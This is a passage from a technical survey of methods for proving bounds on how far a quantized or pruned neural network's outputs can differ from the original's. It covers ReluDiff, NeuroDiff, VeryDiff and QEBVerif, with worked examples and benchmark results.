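The method that takes the least computation stores only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. To find the lower limit of a sum, the tool multiplies positive weights by the lower limits of their inputs and negative weights by the upper limits. For the upper limit, it swaps which limits it uses. The tool doesn't have to cut the set at a ReLU, since it can apply the ReLU to both limits. This works for any activation function that never decreases, including the smooth tanh function, for which exact polyhedra are not available.

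In the example, a₁ lies in [0, 2] and a₂ in [0, 1], so a₁ − 0.5a₂ lies in [−0.5, 2] and b in [0, 2]. The output of g lies in [0, 1.6], so the difference lies in [−1.6, 2]. This gives ε = 2, ten times the true D. No input reaches the upper limit, because it combines a₁ = 2, which requires x = 2, with c = 0, which requires x = 0.

*Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models* (2018) reduces this error by dividing the input set into small boxes and bounding the outputs for each box separately. The error ε falls to 1.2 with 2 equal boxes, to 0.3 with 20, and to 0.21 with 200. This is easy with one input, but a network with five inputs, each divided into 20 parts, would need 3.2 million boxes.

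### Approximate bisimulation error

Xiang and Shao call D the approximate bisimulation error. In computer science, two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other, so that an outside observer can't tell them apart. Approximate bisimulation with precision ε allows their outputs to differ by up to ε. A feedforward network produces one output for each input, with no sequence of steps to match, so for two such networks this is the same as ε-equivalence.

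Definition 5 in the paper mistakenly defines the error as the supremum of all values of ε for which the relation holds. The networks in the example are within 0.2 of each other, so they are also within 0.3, within 10, and within any larger value. The supremum is therefore infinite, as it would be even for two identical networks. The intended error is the smallest valid ε. Equation (11) correctly gives this as D, which is the value computed in the paper.

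### What a bound of 26 is worth

Their first example is a randomly generated network f with one input, one output and five hidden layers of 50 neurons. They trained a smaller network g, with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, on f's inputs and outputs. g has 141 weights and biases, compared with 10,351 in f. NNV then computed ε = 26.1227, which means that f(x) lies within 26.1227 of g(x) for every input x between 0 and 1.

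An ε this large would be useless for a steering controller whose outputs run from −1 to 1, but the outputs of this f are much larger. The plot's axis runs from −900 to −300, so f's outputs span at most 600, and ε is at least 4.4 percent of that span. For comparison, a crude replacement for f, a constant halfway between its lowest and highest outputs, would differ from f by at most half the span, which is up to 300 here. If a compressed network's ε is at least half the span, its guarantee is no better than the constant's.

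Whether 4 or 5 percent is good enough depends on the decision the output is used for. Suppose an alarm should go off when f's output rises above −500. If g returns −540, f's output is at most −513.9, so there is no alarm. If g returns −510, f's output could be anywhere from −536.1 to −483.9, and someone would have to run f to find out whether the alarm should go off. Xiang and Shao use the same reasoning to speed up safety proofs for the ACAS Xu networks by checking g with a margin of ε.

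The paper doesn't specify whether NNV used its exact or its approximate algorithm for this example. If it used the approximate one, the true D may be smaller than 26.1227. Because there is only one input, comparing f and g at a few thousand points would probably show how much smaller. The example is also easy, since most controllers have several inputs and the computation needed for exact sets grows quickly with their number.

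### The version for quantization

Cooke and colleagues apply the construction to a network f and its quantized copy g. The two have the same layers, so the joined network needs no padding. To find the largest difference, they propose either computing the reachable set, as before, or using the Moore–Skelboe algorithm. This algorithm bounds the difference on each box with intervals and always splits the box with the highest bound next. In the small example above, the first three splits lower ε from 2 to 1.2, then to 1 and 0.7. The algorithm concentrates its splits where the difference might be largest, whereas a uniform grid divides every region equally finely.

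They chose Veritex, a reachable-set tool, for their own example, which is the earlier random network with its parameters cut to four decimal places. The computed error of 0.5008 is more than 5,000 times the largest change in any parameter.

Much of this is because they drew f's weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In a layer of 50 ReLU neurons, such weights typically make values about five times larger, and errors from earlier layers grow in the same way. By a rough estimate, this f has outputs in the low hundreds, so an error of 0.5 would be a few tenths of a percent of their size. A trained network usually has smaller weights and would amplify rounding errors less.

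Cooke and colleagues define the error as the largest norm of f(x) − g(x), but the formula they report using takes the largest value of f(x) − g(x) itself. Applied literally, it ignores negative differences. If the small example subtracted f from g, the differences would run from −0.2 to 0.1 and the formula would return 0.1 instead of 0.2. Their model of g rounds only the weights and biases, so the bound does not include errors that a chip can produce by also rounding intermediate values.

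The computed error also applies to only one g, so a different rounding needs a new calculation. *NNV3* (2026), the current version of NNV, adds star sets in which the weights can vary within limits. One such set could cover every rounding of f within those limits.

### How approximation loses the shared input

Joining the networks should solve the problem of subtracting two unrelated output ranges, since both halves receive the same x. But approximation can break that link. Consider the example again with zonotopes. The sum inside a₂ is α, which lies between −1 and 1. The tool doesn't cut at zero. It encloses max(0, α) in the band 0.5α + 0.25 ± 0.25 and describes the position within the band by a new coefficient e, also between −1 and 1. At the end of the joined network this gives

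f(x) − g(x) = 0.075 − 0.05α − 0.125e

which lies in [−0.1, 0.25]. The resulting ε of 0.25 is close to the true D of 0.2, because most of the α in f cancels against the α in g.

Now join f with an exact copy of itself. The true difference is zero everywhere, and the α terms do cancel completely. But the tool encloses a₂ once in each half and gives the copy its own coefficient e′:

f(x) − f(x) = −0.125e + 0.125e′

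For any real input, e and e′ are equal. The zonotope doesn't encode this equality, so the tool has to allow e = −1 together with e′ = 1 and reports a difference of up to 0.25, the same as for f and g. Later layers can amplify this error. If 50 neurons each have an uncertainty of 0.25 and a neuron in the next layer adds them with weights of 1 or −1, the bound for that neuron reaches 12.5, even though the two networks are identical.

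Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) work through a similar case with two inputs in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. They get the interval [−1, 1] for two identical networks, although the true difference is again zero. The standard enclosure described by Teuber and colleagues would give an interval half as wide.

The same thing happens with full-sized tools. Paulsen and colleagues joined networks to identical copies of themselves and used two established verifiers, ReluVal and DeepPoly, to try to prove that the outputs were the same. DeepPoly makes one approximate pass, so it can't prove this even with more time. ReluVal can divide the input region and try again, but it timed out after several hours. Dividing helps because fewer neurons change sign in each part. In the small example, a single cut at x = 1 makes both copies of a₂ exact and reduces the computed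 difference to zero. With hundreds of neurons and several inputs, the number of parts can grow too large.

Joining the two networks brought only a modest gain in one example of a real compression, which rounded the weights of a network with four hidden neurons to whole numbers. Subtracting the separate output intervals gave [−25.76, 22.93] for the difference. ReluVal's method gave [−21.36, 19.13] on the joined network, which is 17 percent narrower.

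Researchers have disagreed about how serious this weakness is, because general-purpose verifiers have improved a great deal since 2020. Teuber and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, one of the strongest, against tools made for comparing two networks, and the specialized tools did better when f and g had similar weights. Paulsen and colleagues' tool, for example, directly bounds the difference between each neuron in f and its counterpart in g, so two identical neurons have a difference of zero from the start.

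## Following the difference layer by layer

For f(x) = 2.1x and g(x) = 2x on [−1, 1], subtracting the separate output ranges gives [−4.1, 4.1] instead of the true [−0.1, 0.1]. A tool that keeps x as a symbol gets the right answer because it can simplify 2.1x − 2x to 0.1x. This stops working once each function's output passes through a ReLU. Since max(0, 2.1x) and max(0, 2x) are not linear in x, a simple tool replaces them with the intervals [0, 2.1] and [0, 2]. Subtracting these gives [−2, 2.1], while the true difference lies in [0, 0.1].

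Differential verification avoids this subtraction by pairing each neuron in f with the neuron in the same position in g, bounding the difference between the two, and carrying that bound forward through the layers. Paulsen and colleagues built the first such tool for neural networks, ReluDiff. They define the difference as g − f, so a positive difference means g's value is larger.

The method requires that neurons in the original network can be paired with neurons in the compressed one. They can still be paired after weights are rounded or set to zero, and a tool can treat a removed neuron as one whose incoming weights are all zero. A student network from distillation often has a different number of layers from its teacher, so its neurons have no natural counterparts. The joined network is more general and can be used in such cases.

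### The difference in a weighted sum

Suppose a neuron has the value a in f and a + d in g. The connection to the next layer has the weight w in f and w + v in g. The difference between the two products is

(w + v)(a + d) − wa = (w + v)d + va

The new difference is the old difference times the new weight, plus the old value times the weight change. ReluDiff sums these terms over all connections into a neuron. It also needs the range of each value a, so it runs an ordinary interval analysis of both networks at the same time.

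Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero. If no weight has changed, it stays at zero in every layer. This is how ReluDiff proves in less than a second that a network is equivalent to an identical copy. If pruning has removed a connection, the new weight is 0 and the weight change is −w. The formula then gives −wa, the negative of what the connection used to contribute.

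### The difference after a ReLU

A neuron is active if its sum is positive for every input in X, and inactive if the sum is never positive. If the sum can be either, the neuron is undecided. A pair of neurons can therefore be in nine combinations of states. With p for the sum in f, q for the sum in g, and d = q − p:

| Neuron in f | Neuron in g | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 |
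| inactive | active | q |
| active | inactive | −p |
| active | active | d |
| inactive | undecided | max(0, q) |
| undecided | inactive | −max(0, p) |
| active | undecided | max(−p, d) |
| undecided | active | min(q, d) |
| undecided | undecided | between min(0, d) and max(0, d) |

If f's neuron is active, its ReLU returns p, so the difference is max(0, p + d) − p, which equals max(−p, d). The entry for an active neuron in g follows in the same way. When both neurons are undecided, the bound holds because the ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart.

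Because of these properties, bounding the difference directly gives much tighter bounds than bounding each network separately and subtracting. Suppose an undecided neuron's sum lies between −10 and 10 in f, and the sum in g is always within 0.1 of it. The two ReLU outputs lie in [0, 10] and [0, 10.1], and subtracting these intervals gives [−10, 10.1]. The last line of the table gives [−0.1, 0.1]. The error from subtracting grows with the size of the values. Following the difference makes the error grow with the distance between the networks instead, and that distance is usually much smaller after mild compression.

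For the opening pair with ReLUs, d is −0.1x, so the table bounds the difference by [−0.1, 0.1]. The true range of g − f is [−0.1, 0]. ReluDiff's published algorithm gave a looser bound of [−0.1, 2] because, when d could have either sign, it used the upper limit of g's neuron instead of that of d. Paulsen and colleagues had not proved the tighter bound when they submitted the paper, but they added a proof in an appendix.

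### An example with rounded weights

The method does much better on Paulsen and colleagues' example with weights rounded to whole numbers, where joining the networks had brought only a modest gain. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output. The input x₁ lies between 4 and 6, and x₂ between 1 and 5. Rounding changes the sums in the first hidden layer as follows:

f: 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ and 1.1x₁ + x₂

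g: 2x₁ − 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂

For the neuron on the left, the difference d before the ReLU is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The neuron's input to the ReLU ranges from −2.9 to 9.3 in f and from −2 to 10 in g, so it can be negative or positive in both. Since d is always positive, the difference after the ReLU lies in [0, 1.1]. Subtracting the two ReLU output ranges would give the wider interval [−9.3, 10].

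For the neuron on the right, the difference is −0.1x₁, which lies between −0.6 and −0.4. This neuron is active in both networks, so the ReLU leaves the difference unchanged. Subtracting the neuron's ranges in the two networks would give the much wider interval [−6.6, 5.6].

ReluDiff repeats these steps for the remaining layers and arrives at a much narrower interval than the two earlier analyses:

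| Method | Interval for the output difference | Proven bound ε |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis of f and g | [−25.76, 22.93] | 25.76 |
| Joined network | [−21.36, 19.13] | 21.36 |
| Difference followed layer by layer | [−0.53, 6.81] | 6.81 |

An ε of 6.81 is still large for this network, since interval analysis shows that its outputs lie between −12.7 and 14.1. But rounding to whole numbers is a drastic change, and the 6.81 comes from a single pass over the whole input region.

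### Choosing which input to split

If a pass doesn't prove the property and a few sample inputs don't disprove it, ReluDiff halves the range of one input and analyzes each half separately. Splitting the input range of the opening pair at x = 0 makes both ReLUs active on one side and inactive on the other, so the bound becomes exact.

With several inputs, the choice of which one to split matters. Paulsen and colleagues illustrate this with the function

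max(0, 5x₁) + max(0, 2x₂) − max(0, x₂)

where x₁ lies in [1, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Interval analysis first gives [4, 17]. Splitting x₁ doesn't improve this, because the ReLU that depends on x₁ is already active everywhere. Splitting x₂ at zero gives the exact range, [5, 16].

ReluVal, the single-network verifier on which ReluDiff builds, splits the range of the input that it estimates has the most influence on the output. It estimates influence by multiplying the width of the input's range by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. If an input affects both networks' outputs strongly but almost equally, splitting its range does little to tighten the bounds on their difference. ReluDiff therefore uses the difference between the two networks' gradients.

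ReluDiff finds the gradients by starting from the output weights and working back to the inputs, multiplying by each layer's weights. At an undecided neuron, it widens the gradient's interval to include zero, since the neuron may be off. In one small example, x₁ has a range 1.5 wide and x₂ a range 1 wide. The gradient of f is 1.1 for x₁ and between −0.5 and 0 for x₂. Multiplying each range's width by the largest size of its gradient gives scores of 1.65 and 0.5, so ReluVal would split x₁. The gradient of g is 1.2 for x₁ and between −1 and 0 for x₂, so the two gradients differ by 0.1 for x₁ and by up to 1 for x₂. ReluDiff uses these differences in place of the gradients, which gives scores of 0.15 and 1, so it splits x₂.

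Each round of splitting can double the number of pieces, so tighter bounds save a lot of work. For one set of input regions on 42 ACAS Xu networks, ReluDiff verified 66,000 pieces, which had gone through about 14 splits on average. ReluVal, working on the joined networks, needed about 29 splits on average and more than 66 million pieces.

### ReluDiff's results

Paulsen and colleagues tested 49 networks: the 45 ACAS Xu networks, three that classify images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and one that recognizes a person's activity from phone sensors. They made g by cutting the weights of f from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about three significant digits. Each property combined a network with an input region and a tolerance ε, and each tool had 30 minutes to prove it. The other two tools analyzed the joined networks.

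| Networks | Inputs | ε | Properties | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 0.05 | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST | 784 | 1 | 600 | 522 | 344 | 314 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 0.25 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

Of the 97 properties that ReluDiff could not prove, 78 involved the largest network, with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and allowed every pixel of an image to change by up to 3 of 255 gray levels. When only three pixels could change, but by any amount, all three tools proved most of the properties.

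These proofs are weaker than full ε-equivalence in L∞ because ReluDiff checked the score of only one chosen class or action. The tolerance was also generous for such mild rounding. ACAS Xu scores range from −0.5 to 0.5, so an ε of 0.05 lets a score move by 5% of its range in either direction.

### Tilted bounds and extra symbols

ReluDiff loses information whenever a neuron is undecided, because it replaces a symbolic expression with two numbers. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, found a way to keep part of the expression. In their example, rounding changes a neuron's sum from 1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂ to 2x₁ − 2x₂, where both inputs lie in [−2, 2]. The difference d is 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which lies in [−0.4, 0.4], and the neuron is undecided in both networks. ReluDiff passes the interval [−0.4, 0.4] on to the next layer. NeuroDiff passes on two linear expressions:

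0.5d − 0.2 ≤ difference after the ReLU ≤ 0.5d + 0.2

On a graph, ReluDiff's limits are flat planes and NeuroDiff's are tilted. The distance between them falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Since d still contains x₁ and x₂, these terms can cancel against others in later layers. If d runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the general limits are

lower: −l(d − u)/(u − l),  upper: u(d − l)/(u − l)

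NeuroDiff can also introduce a new symbol, x₃, for the difference after an undecided ReLU. Suppose two neurons in the next layer both receive this difference with a weight of 1, and the output subtracts one from the other. If the tool stores only the interval [−0.4, 0.4] for each neuron, the result is [−0.8, 0.8]. With the symbol, the subtraction is x₃ − x₃, which is zero.

In the full example, subtracting separate bounds for the two networks gives ε = 21.83, and ReluDiff gives 3.11. The tilted planes lower this to 1.97, and adding the symbol lowers it to 1.65.

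Each symbol adds computing time because it enlarges the matrices. NeuroDiff also does not define new symbols in terms of older ones. When it creates a symbol in a later layer, it replaces the older symbols in that expression with their lower and upper bounds, which are linear expressions in the inputs, so the older symbols can no longer cancel. NeuroDiff therefore limits the number of symbols and gives priority to the earliest layers, where an error has the most layers left to grow through.

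The two techniques work much better together than alone. On the largest MNIST network, with changes of up to 8 gray levels in every pixel, Paulsen and Wang measured the average ε after a single pass. It was 3.80 for an upgraded ReluDiff, 3.77 with only the symbols added, 2.39 with only the tilted planes added, and 1.30 with both. This is probably because, with flat limits, the next undecided neuron converts a symbol directly back into numbers.

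The ACAS Xu experiments also included a stricter tolerance, ε = 0.01. NeuroDiff's listed results add up to 138 proofs, against 91 for the upgraded ReluDiff, a gain of 47, although the paper's text gives 53. On one set of 42 networks, NeuroDiff took 3.8 seconds and ReluDiff took 9,115. Five runs that reached the 30-minute limit account for 9,000 seconds of ReluDiff's total, so the measured speedup depends heavily on the limit.

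The gain was also large on the biggest MNIST network. When 24 pixels of an image could take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 properties and the upgraded ReluDiff proved one. With 27 pixels, NeuroDiff proved 83 and the upgraded ReluDiff proved none.

### Difference zonotopes

A zonotope is a set described by a center plus a sum of generators, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. In one dimension, its range is the center plus or minus the sum of the generators' absolute values. For example, 3 + 2α − β, where α and β are the coefficients, has the range 3 ± (2 + 1), or [0, 6].

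VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, carries three zonotopes through the layers, one each for f, g and their difference. All three use the same coefficients for the inputs. For a weighted sum, VeryDiff updates the difference zonotope with the same rule as ReluDiff and adds any change in the bias.

At a ReLU, the difference stays linear in six of the nine combinations. If both neurons are decided, it is 0, q, −p or d. If one is inactive and the other undecided, the difference is the undecided neuron's output, with a minus sign if that neuron is in f. The difference zonotope can reuse the linear expression for this output from the zonotope of the neuron's own network. That expression is an approximation, but reusing it adds no further error. The other three combinations pair an undecided neuron with an active or another undecided one, and VeryDiff adds a new generator to cover the error.

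The opening pair with ReLUs shows how much this helps. The standard zonotope for max(0, 2.1x) is 1.05x + 0.525 + 0.525e, and the one for max(0, 2x) is x + 0.5 + 0.5e′. Subtracting f's from g's gives

−0.05x − 0.025 + 0.5e′ − 0.525e

which lies in [−1.1, 1.05]. The difference zonotope starts from d = −0.1x and becomes −0.05x + 0.05e″, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1].

When both neurons are undecided, the size of the new generator depends only on the range of d. For two identical networks, d is zero, so the generator is also zero. In Athavale and colleagues' example, where subtracting two identical networks gave [−1, 1], the difference zonotope gives exactly 0.

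The new coefficients serve the same purpose as NeuroDiff's extra symbols. Each undecided pair that needs a coefficient gets one, and later coefficients do not erase earlier ones.

If ε is still too large, VeryDiff halves an input range too. When choosing which input to narrow, it considers indirect effects, since narrowing an input may settle an undecided neuron and so remove an approximation error. For each coefficient that a ReLU has added, the tool records how strongly every input affects that ReLU's neuron. Teuber and colleagues do not guarantee that this splitting will eventually settle every query.

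### VeryDiff against other verifiers

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other tools on full ε-equivalence, which covers all outputs. For ACAS Xu they used 306 queries with ε = 0.05, on networks from which pruning had removed 5 to 30 percent of the neurons. For MNIST they used 701 queries with ε = 1, on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons from which pruning had removed 5 percent. They left out the 16-bit networks used in the earlier experiments because none of the tools fully accounts for floating-point rounding errors.

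| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | MNIST: proved | MNIST: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

Marabou is another general-purpose verifier, and NNEquiv is the tool from *Geometric Path Enumeration*. Each tool had two minutes per query on a single processor core. This setup disadvantages α,β-CROWN, which can use graphics processors.

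A counterexample is an input at which f and g differ by more than ε, so finding one settles a query, just as a proof would. VeryDiff settled all but three of the ACAS Xu queries. About half of the answers were counterexamples, even though Teuber and colleagues had already excluded queries in which the middle of the input region was itself a counterexample. Pruning at these rates therefore often changed a score by more than a twentieth of its range.

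On MNIST, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62. Teuber and colleagues suspect this is because α,β-CROWN starts by searching for them. VeryDiff left 287 of the 701 MNIST queries unsettled.

On NeuroDiff's easier task, which covers only one output, VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu properties to NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 MNIST properties to NeuroDiff's 410.

To measure how much of the advantage comes from following the difference, Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff without its difference zonotopes, subtracting the zonotopes of f and g instead. On ACAS Xu, this version proved 149 properties, compared with 150 for the full version, and was slightly faster in the median case. On MNIST, it proved only 23, compared with 352. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so a tool can split the input ranges until most neurons are decided, and subtraction then gives tight bounds. This would take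 far too many splits on MNIST, where networks have 784 inputs.

ReluDiff's large advantage on ACAS Xu does not necessarily contradict this, because that experiment compared different tools. It also used 16-bit rounding, which changes a network much less than removing up to 30 percent of its neurons.

Following the difference helps less as the weights of f and g become more different. The update rule multiplies every weight change by the neuron's value, so large changes produce wide difference bounds. Teuber and colleagues measured this on small networks that classify rice varieties, using a related property based on the network's confidence. When the absolute values of the weight changes added up to less than 20, following the difference made the median proof over 100 times faster. The speedup was smaller for larger changes and for networks with four hidden layers instead of two.

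Retraining after pruning also changes the remaining weights. For another 3,200 MNIST queries, Teuber and colleagues removed 21 or 51 percent of the weights and retrained the networks. VeryDiff proved 484 properties with difference zonotopes and 106 without them, but even with them it left three quarters of the queries undecided.

### Extensions in 2026

Recent work has applied the same ideas to global robustness, which asks whether a single network gives similar outputs for any two similar inputs. Athavale and colleagues built their tool, TwoSafe, on VeryDiff. Here the two inputs differ, so the difference can't start at zero. For two numbers between 0 and 1 that are at most 0.1 apart, they write

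x = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05t,  y = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05u

where s, t and u each lie between −1 and 1. The shared coefficient s moves both inputs together, while t and u let them differ. Together the formulas cover every allowed pair and no others. TwoSafe handled networks with 500 neurons in one layer or 50 in each of six layers, while the best previous tool for the same kind of property had reached 15 neurons. The encoding might also suit compressed controllers, since f and g receive different inputs once their actions have diverged, but Athavale and colleagues tested it only on single networks.

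*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a tool that splits the problem by the sign of the difference d between paired neurons instead of the sign of one neuron's sum. Suppose d lies in [−0.4, 0.4] and both neurons are undecided. Without the split, the tilted planes bounding this difference after the ReLU are 0.4 apart everywhere. If SABRE treats d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0 as separate cases, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and d in each, so the gap is at most 0.4 and shrinks to zero as d approaches zero.

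SABRE estimates which pair would tighten the output bound most if split, and splits that pair first. On 817 problems, including some on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, it solved more than methods that split individual neurons. These problems concerned global robustness, but the rule for an undecided pair is the same when the neurons belong to f and g, so splitting on the sign of d should work for compressed networks too.

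### Why some pairs remain out of reach

Deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete partly because it includes the standard problem of verifying a single network. If g always returns 0, for instance, f and g are ε-equivalent exactly when the size of f's output never exceeds ε. Deciding whether any input violates such a limit is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

This result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular pair of networks may be much easier. The number of undecided neurons often matters more than the size of the network. NeuroDiff proved properties of a network with 4,096 hidden neurons for small changes to an image, while VeryDiff ran out of time on many queries about a network with only 200. A larger input region leaves more neurons undecided. For an image with 784 pixels, raising the allowed change from 4 to 6 gray levels per pixel multiplies the region's volume by about 10¹³⁸.

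In practice, an engineer can make a proof more likely by choosing a smaller region, accepting a larger ε or compressing the network less.

All of these networks are tiny compared with language models. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) deals with large models, but it checks whether implementations of a model in different software frameworks are equivalent, which does not bound the effect of pruning or rounding the weights.

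## Rounded arithmetic and removed neurons

Differential verification works best when f and g have the same shape and calculate with real numbers. It also relies on ReLU never moving two numbers further apart. Compressing a network for a real chip often breaks these conditions. A chip that calculates with integers rounds the result of every layer, and rounding can move numbers further apart. With a rounding step of 0.25, 0.374 becomes 0.25 and 0.376 becomes 0.5, so a difference of 0.002 grows to 0.25. Pruning also leaves some neurons of f without a counterpart in g.

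### Rounding the weights or rounding everything

Weight-only quantization stores rounded weights but still calculates with floating-point numbers. Full quantization also rounds the inputs and the output of every hidden layer, so the chip can use integer arithmetic. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff can handle only the first kind. *QEBVerif* extends their approach to full quantization (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022).

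Their example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f: h₁ = max(0, 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂), h₂ = max(0, −0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂), y = 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂

g: h₁ = max(0, 1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂), h₂ = max(0, −0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂), y = 0.25h₁ + 0.75h₂

The weights of g are multiples of 0.25. Under full quantization, g also rounds its hidden values to multiples of 0.25 and clips them at 3.75. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 15, which f divides by 15 and g by 16.

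For the input (9, 6), f calculates h₁ = 0.64 and h₂ = 0 and returns 0.192. In g, the sum for h₁ is 0.609, which rounds to 0.5, and h₂ is again 0, so g returns 0.125. The outputs differ by 0.067. If g did not round hidden values, it would return 0.152, and the difference would be 0.040.

Over the nine inputs within one step of (9, 6), D is 0.067 for full quantization and 0.044 for weight-only quantization. A tool that ignores the rounding of hidden values could therefore accept a bound of ε = 0.05 that the network on the chip violates. At the input (10, 5), however, rounding raises h₁ from 0.703 to 0.75 and lowers the difference from 0.0442 to 0.0325.

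### Carrying the difference through rounding and clipping

QEBVerif defines X as the set of all whole-number inputs whose coordinates each differ by at most r from those of a chosen input. If the chosen input is (9, 6) and r = 3, x₁ runs from 6 to 12 and x₂ from 3 to 9.

Because f and g scale the inputs differently, the difference g − f doesn't start at zero. It lies in [−0.05, −0.025] for x₁ and [−0.0375, −0.0125] for x₂. With 8-bit inputs, the divisors are 255 and 256, and the mismatch shrinks to 0.4 percent. Both networks start from the same whole number, so ε excludes the error from rounding the sensor reading.

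QEBVerif uses the same update rule as ReluDiff for the weighted sums. That rule puts the difference for h₁ in [−0.069, 0.008]. Rounding can then move g's sum by up to half a step, 0.125, in either direction, so the interval widens to [−0.194, 0.133].

The activation step has more cases than in ReluDiff. A neuron in f is still active, inactive or undecided. Its partner in g clips its sum to between 0 and t. The partner's possible sums can all lie below, between or above these limits, or span one or both, so it has six states and the pair has eighteen combinations. If both sums are positive and g's may exceed t, the difference after the activation is min(d, t − p), where p is the sum in f and d is the difference between the sums. With t = 3.75, sums of 5 in f and 5.1 in g differ by only 0.1, but g clips its sum to 3.75, so the difference becomes −1.25.

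The values in the example stay well below the clipping limit. For h₂, the difference before the activation lies in [−0.204, 0.123]. Since h₂ is at most 0.2 in f and never negative in g, QEBVerif can raise the lower bound to −0.2. The output layer adds no rounding, and the final interval is [−0.245, 0.118].

The proven bound ε is therefore 0.245. Subtracting plain interval bounds on the two outputs would give 0.354. Trying all 49 inputs gives D = 0.152, at the input (6, 8). At that input, h₂ is 0.147 in f, while in g the sum of 0.094 rounds to zero. The allowance for rounding accounts for half of ε, which would be 0.123 without it.

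These allowances add up over many layers. A second, symbolic version of the method stores each neuron's bounds as linear expressions in the inputs, as NeuroDiff does. It takes longer but usually gives tighter bounds.

### The exact fallback

If the computed interval doesn't fit within the required tolerance, QEBVerif translates the question into a mixed-integer linear program. This is a list of linear constraints in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A ReLU y = max(0, p) becomes four constraints:

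y ≥ 0,  y ≥ p,  y ≤ Mv,  y ≤ p + M(1 − v)

Here v must be 0 or 1, and M is a very large number. The constraints force y to be 0 when v is 0 and to equal p when v is 1. Rounding a sum s to a whole number n takes two more constraints, which keep n within half a step of s. A final constraint requires f and g to differ by at least ε. Any solution is a counterexample to the bound, and if the solver shows that no solution exists, it has proved the bound.

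With enough time, this settles every query. To shorten the search, QEBVerif fixes v for neurons whose state is already known. It can also add the difference intervals of the hidden neurons as constraints.

### What QEBVerif could prove

Zhang and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network and five networks for MNIST digits. The inputs had 8 bits, and the weights and hidden values had 4, 6, 8 or 10. On MNIST, every pixel could change by up to 3 gray levels, and the tolerance ε ranged from 1 to 8. Each query covered only the score of the class that f had chosen. The table shows how many of 150 queries the symbolic version proved for each network before any use of the exact program:

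| Hidden layers | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits, subtracting separate ranges | Seconds per query, symbolic, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 88 | 130 | 136 | 64 | 1.4 |
| 2 × 100 | 49 | 88 | 108 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 3 × 100 | 1 | 70 | 86 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 2 × 512 | 35 | 102 | 128 | 1 | 21 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 1 | 22 | 27 | 0 | 274 |

The number of bits affects how far the outputs differ much more than it affects accuracy. The 4-bit copies were at most 1.2 points less accurate than the originals, and the 6-bit copy of the largest network was slightly more accurate than its original.

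On the ACAS Xu network with r = 3, the symbolic version proved 24 of 25 queries at 8 bits and all 25 at 10 bits. At 4 bits it proved none, while simple subtraction proved 15. The symbolic interval for the output was 146 wide on average, compared with 0.7 for subtraction. Zhang and colleagues explain that the large rounding allowances accumulate and grow from layer to layer. Subtraction avoids this because it bounds g separately, and clipping limits the size of g's hidden values.

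The symbolic version alone proved 60 percent of 2,700 queries, which excluded the largest MNIST network. Adding the exact program, with an hour per query and up to 24 processor threads, settled 86 percent. The extra constraints on hidden neurons settled 79 more queries, raising the total to 89 percent.

QEBVerif assumes a simpler kind of quantization than common software uses, in which all scales are powers of two. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, allows any scale s and a zero point z, the integer that represents zero. It stores x as x/s + z, rounded to an integer. With s = 0.05 and z = 50, the integers from 0 to 255 cover the range from −2.5 to 10.25.

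Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, encode this arithmetic exactly. Their tool, EQV, checks whether small input changes can alter a quantized network's answer. They leave the comparison with the original network to future work. On a network with two layers of 512 neurons and changes of up to 4 gray levels, solving the exact encoding alone ran out of time on 97 of 100 images. When interval analysis and a search for counterexamples ran first, 15 were left unresolved.

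### Bounds from quadratic constraints

Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, don't follow the difference from layer to layer. They describe both networks with quadratic constraints and combine these into a single proof. For a ReLU y = max(0, s), the main constraints are

y ≥ 0,  y − s ≥ 0,  y(y − s) = 0

Only the correct y satisfies all three constraints. Other constraints describe the range of the inputs and link different neurons. For instance, the product of one neuron's output and another's gap y − s can't be negative.

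A small example shows how the constraints prove a bound. Let f(x) = max(0, x) and g(x) = 0.8·max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1, and write y for max(0, x). The squared difference is 0.04y². The input range gives 1 − x² ≥ 0, and the ReLU gives xy − y² = 0. To prove that the squared difference is at most 0.04, add multiples of these two expressions to 0.04y² − 0.04:

0.04y² − 0.04 + 0.04(1 − x²) + 0.08(xy − y²) = −0.04(x − y)²

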